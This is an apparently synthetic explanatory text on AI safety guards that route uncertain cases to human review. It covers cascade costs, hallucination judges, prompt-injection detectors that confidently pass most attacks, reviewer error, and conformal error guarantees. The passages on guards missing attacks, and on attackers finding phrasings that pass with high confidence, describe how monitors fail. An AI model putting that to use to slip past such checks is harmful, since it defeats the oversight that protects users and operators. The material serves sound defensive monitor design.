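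A 2-billion-parameter guard that passed some inputs to an 8-billion-parameter guard came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to size, running the small guard on every input costs 25% as much as running the large one on every input. The large guard must then have processed about 20% of the inputs to bring the total to 45%.

Losing one percentage point of accuracy can matter a lot when harmful inputs are rare. If 5% of inputs are harmful and the entire loss comes from misses, the cheaper system misses an extra fifth of all harmful inputs. An operator should therefore compare the two systems' flags and passes separately before switching.

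In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a cascade from three judges that are cheap to run and return a probability instead of written text. Each judge refers a fixed share of its least confident cases to the next. The cascade beat the best single judge by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three of five types of error. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the shares on the same items they used for testing.

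Their results for single judges suggest a way to use the verdict as well as the confidence. Two judges, pplx and gpt-6-sol, were equally good at spotting answers that their source didn't support, with a balanced accuracy of 82.7%. But they made opposite mistakes:

| Judge | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Flags that are right | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 92% | 85% |
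| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 64% | 96% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the error rates and the share of answers that were bad (35%). Software could accept every flag from pplx, pass the answers that both judges pass, and send the rest to a person. That person would have to review at least a quarter of the answers, but the software would rely on each judge only for the verdict that judge usually gets right.

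### When the guard confidently passes attacks

Sending low-confidence cases to review works badly if a guard makes its worst mistakes with high confidence. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) shows this for prompt injection. The study tested two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 and Jev on 47,611 examples, 88% of them attacks. Each system sent its least confident cases to GPT-5.5, which made the final decision.

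At a threshold of 0.5, the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks. It gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 0.011, or about 99% confidence that they were benign. Temperature scaling raised this average probability to 0.287 but did not change the order of the review queue.

Lan and colleagues then measured how many cases each system had to escalate to miss at most 1% of attacks. The middle column below shows how many it would have had to escalate if it had chosen only missed attacks and the reviewer had caught them all.

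| System | Attacks missed at 0.5 | Escalation needed with perfect selection | Actual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 93% | 81% | 91.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 91% | 79% | 92.5% |
| Jev | 65% | 56% | 92.6% |

Better confidence scores wouldn't have helped Prompt Guard 2 much. Attacks made up so much of the test, and it missed so many of them, that even perfect selection would have sent about four fifths of the cases to review. Better scores could have helped Jev much more.

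Using separate review bands for flags and passes would have sent many fewer of Jev's cases to review. About 15,000 of its verdicts at the 0.5 threshold were flags, and 98% of those were right. But it decided only about 3,500 cases automatically, so at least 11,500 flags went to the reviewer. If the system had accepted every flag and kept the same rule for passes, it would have escalated at most 68% of cases. It would have missed no more attacks than before, and its false-alarm rate would have risen by at most five percentage points. Jev's flags were so precise partly because most test cases were attacks, so the reduction in reviews might be smaller elsewhere.

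Lan and colleagues set the reviewer's threshold very low, at 0.053, to miss as few attacks as possible. On the calibration data, the reviewer missed none but flagged 98.6% of benign inputs. In the main test, the complete systems wrongly blocked 41% to 46% of benign inputs.

Even with a miss rate of 1%, the system with the larger Prompt Guard 2 let through about 3,350 benign inputs and 420 attacks, so 11% of what it passed was harmful. The same error rates would give a far lower percentage in ordinary traffic, where attacks are much rarer.

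The unusual mixture of inputs also affects the comparison of penalties. Lan and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review, which gives the three systems an average of 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking everything, with no guard or reviewer, would average only 0.12, because just 12% of the inputs are benign. Their results are good evidence that a review queue can fail to catch confident misses, but an operator can't use them to decide how much ordinary traffic to escalate.

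### Reviewers' mistakes

Selective risk leaves out the cases that go to review, so it can't show how many mistakes the whole system makes. Write $c$ for coverage, $R$ for selective risk and $e$ for the reviewers' error rate on the cases they see. The overall error rate is

$$cR + (1-c)e$$

When half of Gemma's verdicts go to review, the overall error rate is 4.2% plus half of $e$, the reviewers' error rate. Review lowers the overall rate from the original 17.3% if reviewers are wrong on fewer than 26% of their cases, which is the model's own error rate on that half. On the other half, reviewers would have to be wrong on fewer than 8.4% of cases to improve on the model.

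Reviewers must be much more accurate to reduce errors on confident passes than on uncertain cases. Suppose they miss 10% of harmful messages and wrongly block 5% of benign ones. In the 10,000-message example, they make about 100 mistakes on the 1,600 messages scored 0.30 or 0.70, compared with the guard's 560. On the 8,000 passes scored 0.02, however, they make about 410 mistakes, compared with the guard's 240. They catch 216 of the 240 harmful messages the guard missed but wrongly block 388 benign ones. Reviewing these passes is worthwhile only if missing a harmful message is sufficiently worse than blocking a benign one.

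These error rates are only illustrative. Bachar and colleagues assume that human reviewers are always right, and Hu and Na measured only the verdicts left to the software. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about AI agents in businesses, notes that when a person handles the difficult cases, the system's reliability depends on that person's review.

Reviewers may also apply a different standard from the one behind the guard's labels. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how users, AI systems and professional moderators judged uncivil comments. Their standards differed, especially for hate speech, and Barnoy concludes that the three aren't interchangeable. When a moderator overturns a verdict, the guard may have made a mistake, or the moderator may interpret the policy differently from the way the guard's labels do.

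### Guaranteeing an error rate

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use labelled cases to limit a system's error rate without assuming that its scores are calibrated. Instead of a single label, it gives each case a set of plausible labels. A version for guards with a 5% limit works like this:

1. Score some labelled cases that the guard wasn't trained on.
2. For a new case, rule out "benign" if at most 5% of the benign cases, counting the new one, score at least as high. Rule out "harmful" if at most 5% of the harmful cases, again counting the new one, score as low or lower.
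3. Flag the case if only "harmful" is left, pass it if only "benign" is left, and send it to review if both or neither are left.

This is the label-conditional version, which *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses to sort scans into benign, malignant and uncertain. With $C$ for the set of plausible labels and $\varepsilon$ for the error limit, it guarantees that

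$$P(Y \in C \mid Y = y) \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{for each true label } y$$

A guard with a 5% limit will therefore automatically pass at most 5% of harmful cases and flag at most 5% of benign ones, on average. Its verdicts can still be unreliable. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 messages are harmful. If the guard flags 450 of the 9,000 benign messages, which the limit allows, and 500 of the harmful ones, 47% of its automatic flags are wrong.

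The simplest version of conformal prediction, which limits only the overall error rate, has a similar gap. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, explain why. A set with both labels always contains the right one, and an empty set never does. All other errors must fall on the cases with a single label, which are the ones the software decides. Their error rate is

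$$\frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty set})}{P(\text{single label})}$$

With a 5% limit and no empty sets, software that decides 40% of cases gets 12.5% of those decisions wrong. The error rate for a particular verdict can be much higher. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) describes a drug-discovery data set where more than 30% of the confident "active" predictions were wrong, although the overall limit was 1%.

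A guarantee limits errors among flags or passes only if it is conditional on the selection. Jin and Ren compare each selected case only with labelled cases that the same rule would have selected. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the same approach. For a guard with fixed cutoffs, this means comparing new flags with labelled flags and new passes with labelled passes.

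With fixed cutoffs, an operator can also count mistakes in a labelled sample and calculate an upper limit on the error rate, as in the audits described earlier. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses such a limit to decide when a simple model can replace a complex one. Poor calibration doesn't invalidate the limit, but it can change how many cases the software handles without review.

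Checking automatic passes takes far more labels than checking automatic flags because the error limit for passes is stricter. For 90% confidence that at most 5% of automatic flags are wrong, reviewers need to label 45 flags and find no mistakes, but for the same confidence that at most 0.1% of automatic passes are harmful, they need to label about 2,300 passes and find none harmful.

The operator must choose the cutoff before looking at these labels. Uddin and colleagues instead try cutoffs in order until one meets the limit, which makes it more likely that a bad cutoff passes by luck. They justify this with fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires stopping at the first failure.

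Rava and Gang's procedure searches many pairs of cutoffs and sends cases that score between the two cutoffs to review. For each true label, one statistical bound covers the whole search, so no correction is needed for the number of pairs tried. The procedure limits the error rate separately for the harmful and the benign cases that the software decides, so it would address the 43% miss rate in the earlier table. But like other guarantees based on the true label, it doesn't limit the share of flags or passes that are wrong.

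One advantage of limits based on the true label is that they still hold if only the prevalence changes, while limits based on the verdict don't because precision and the false omission rate change with prevalence.

Standard conformal guarantees assume that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Limits based on the true label require this only within the harmful cases and within the benign ones. New kinds of attack violate even that weaker condition. If attackers find a phrasing that the guard passes with high confidence, a limit calculated from last month's attacks no longer applies.
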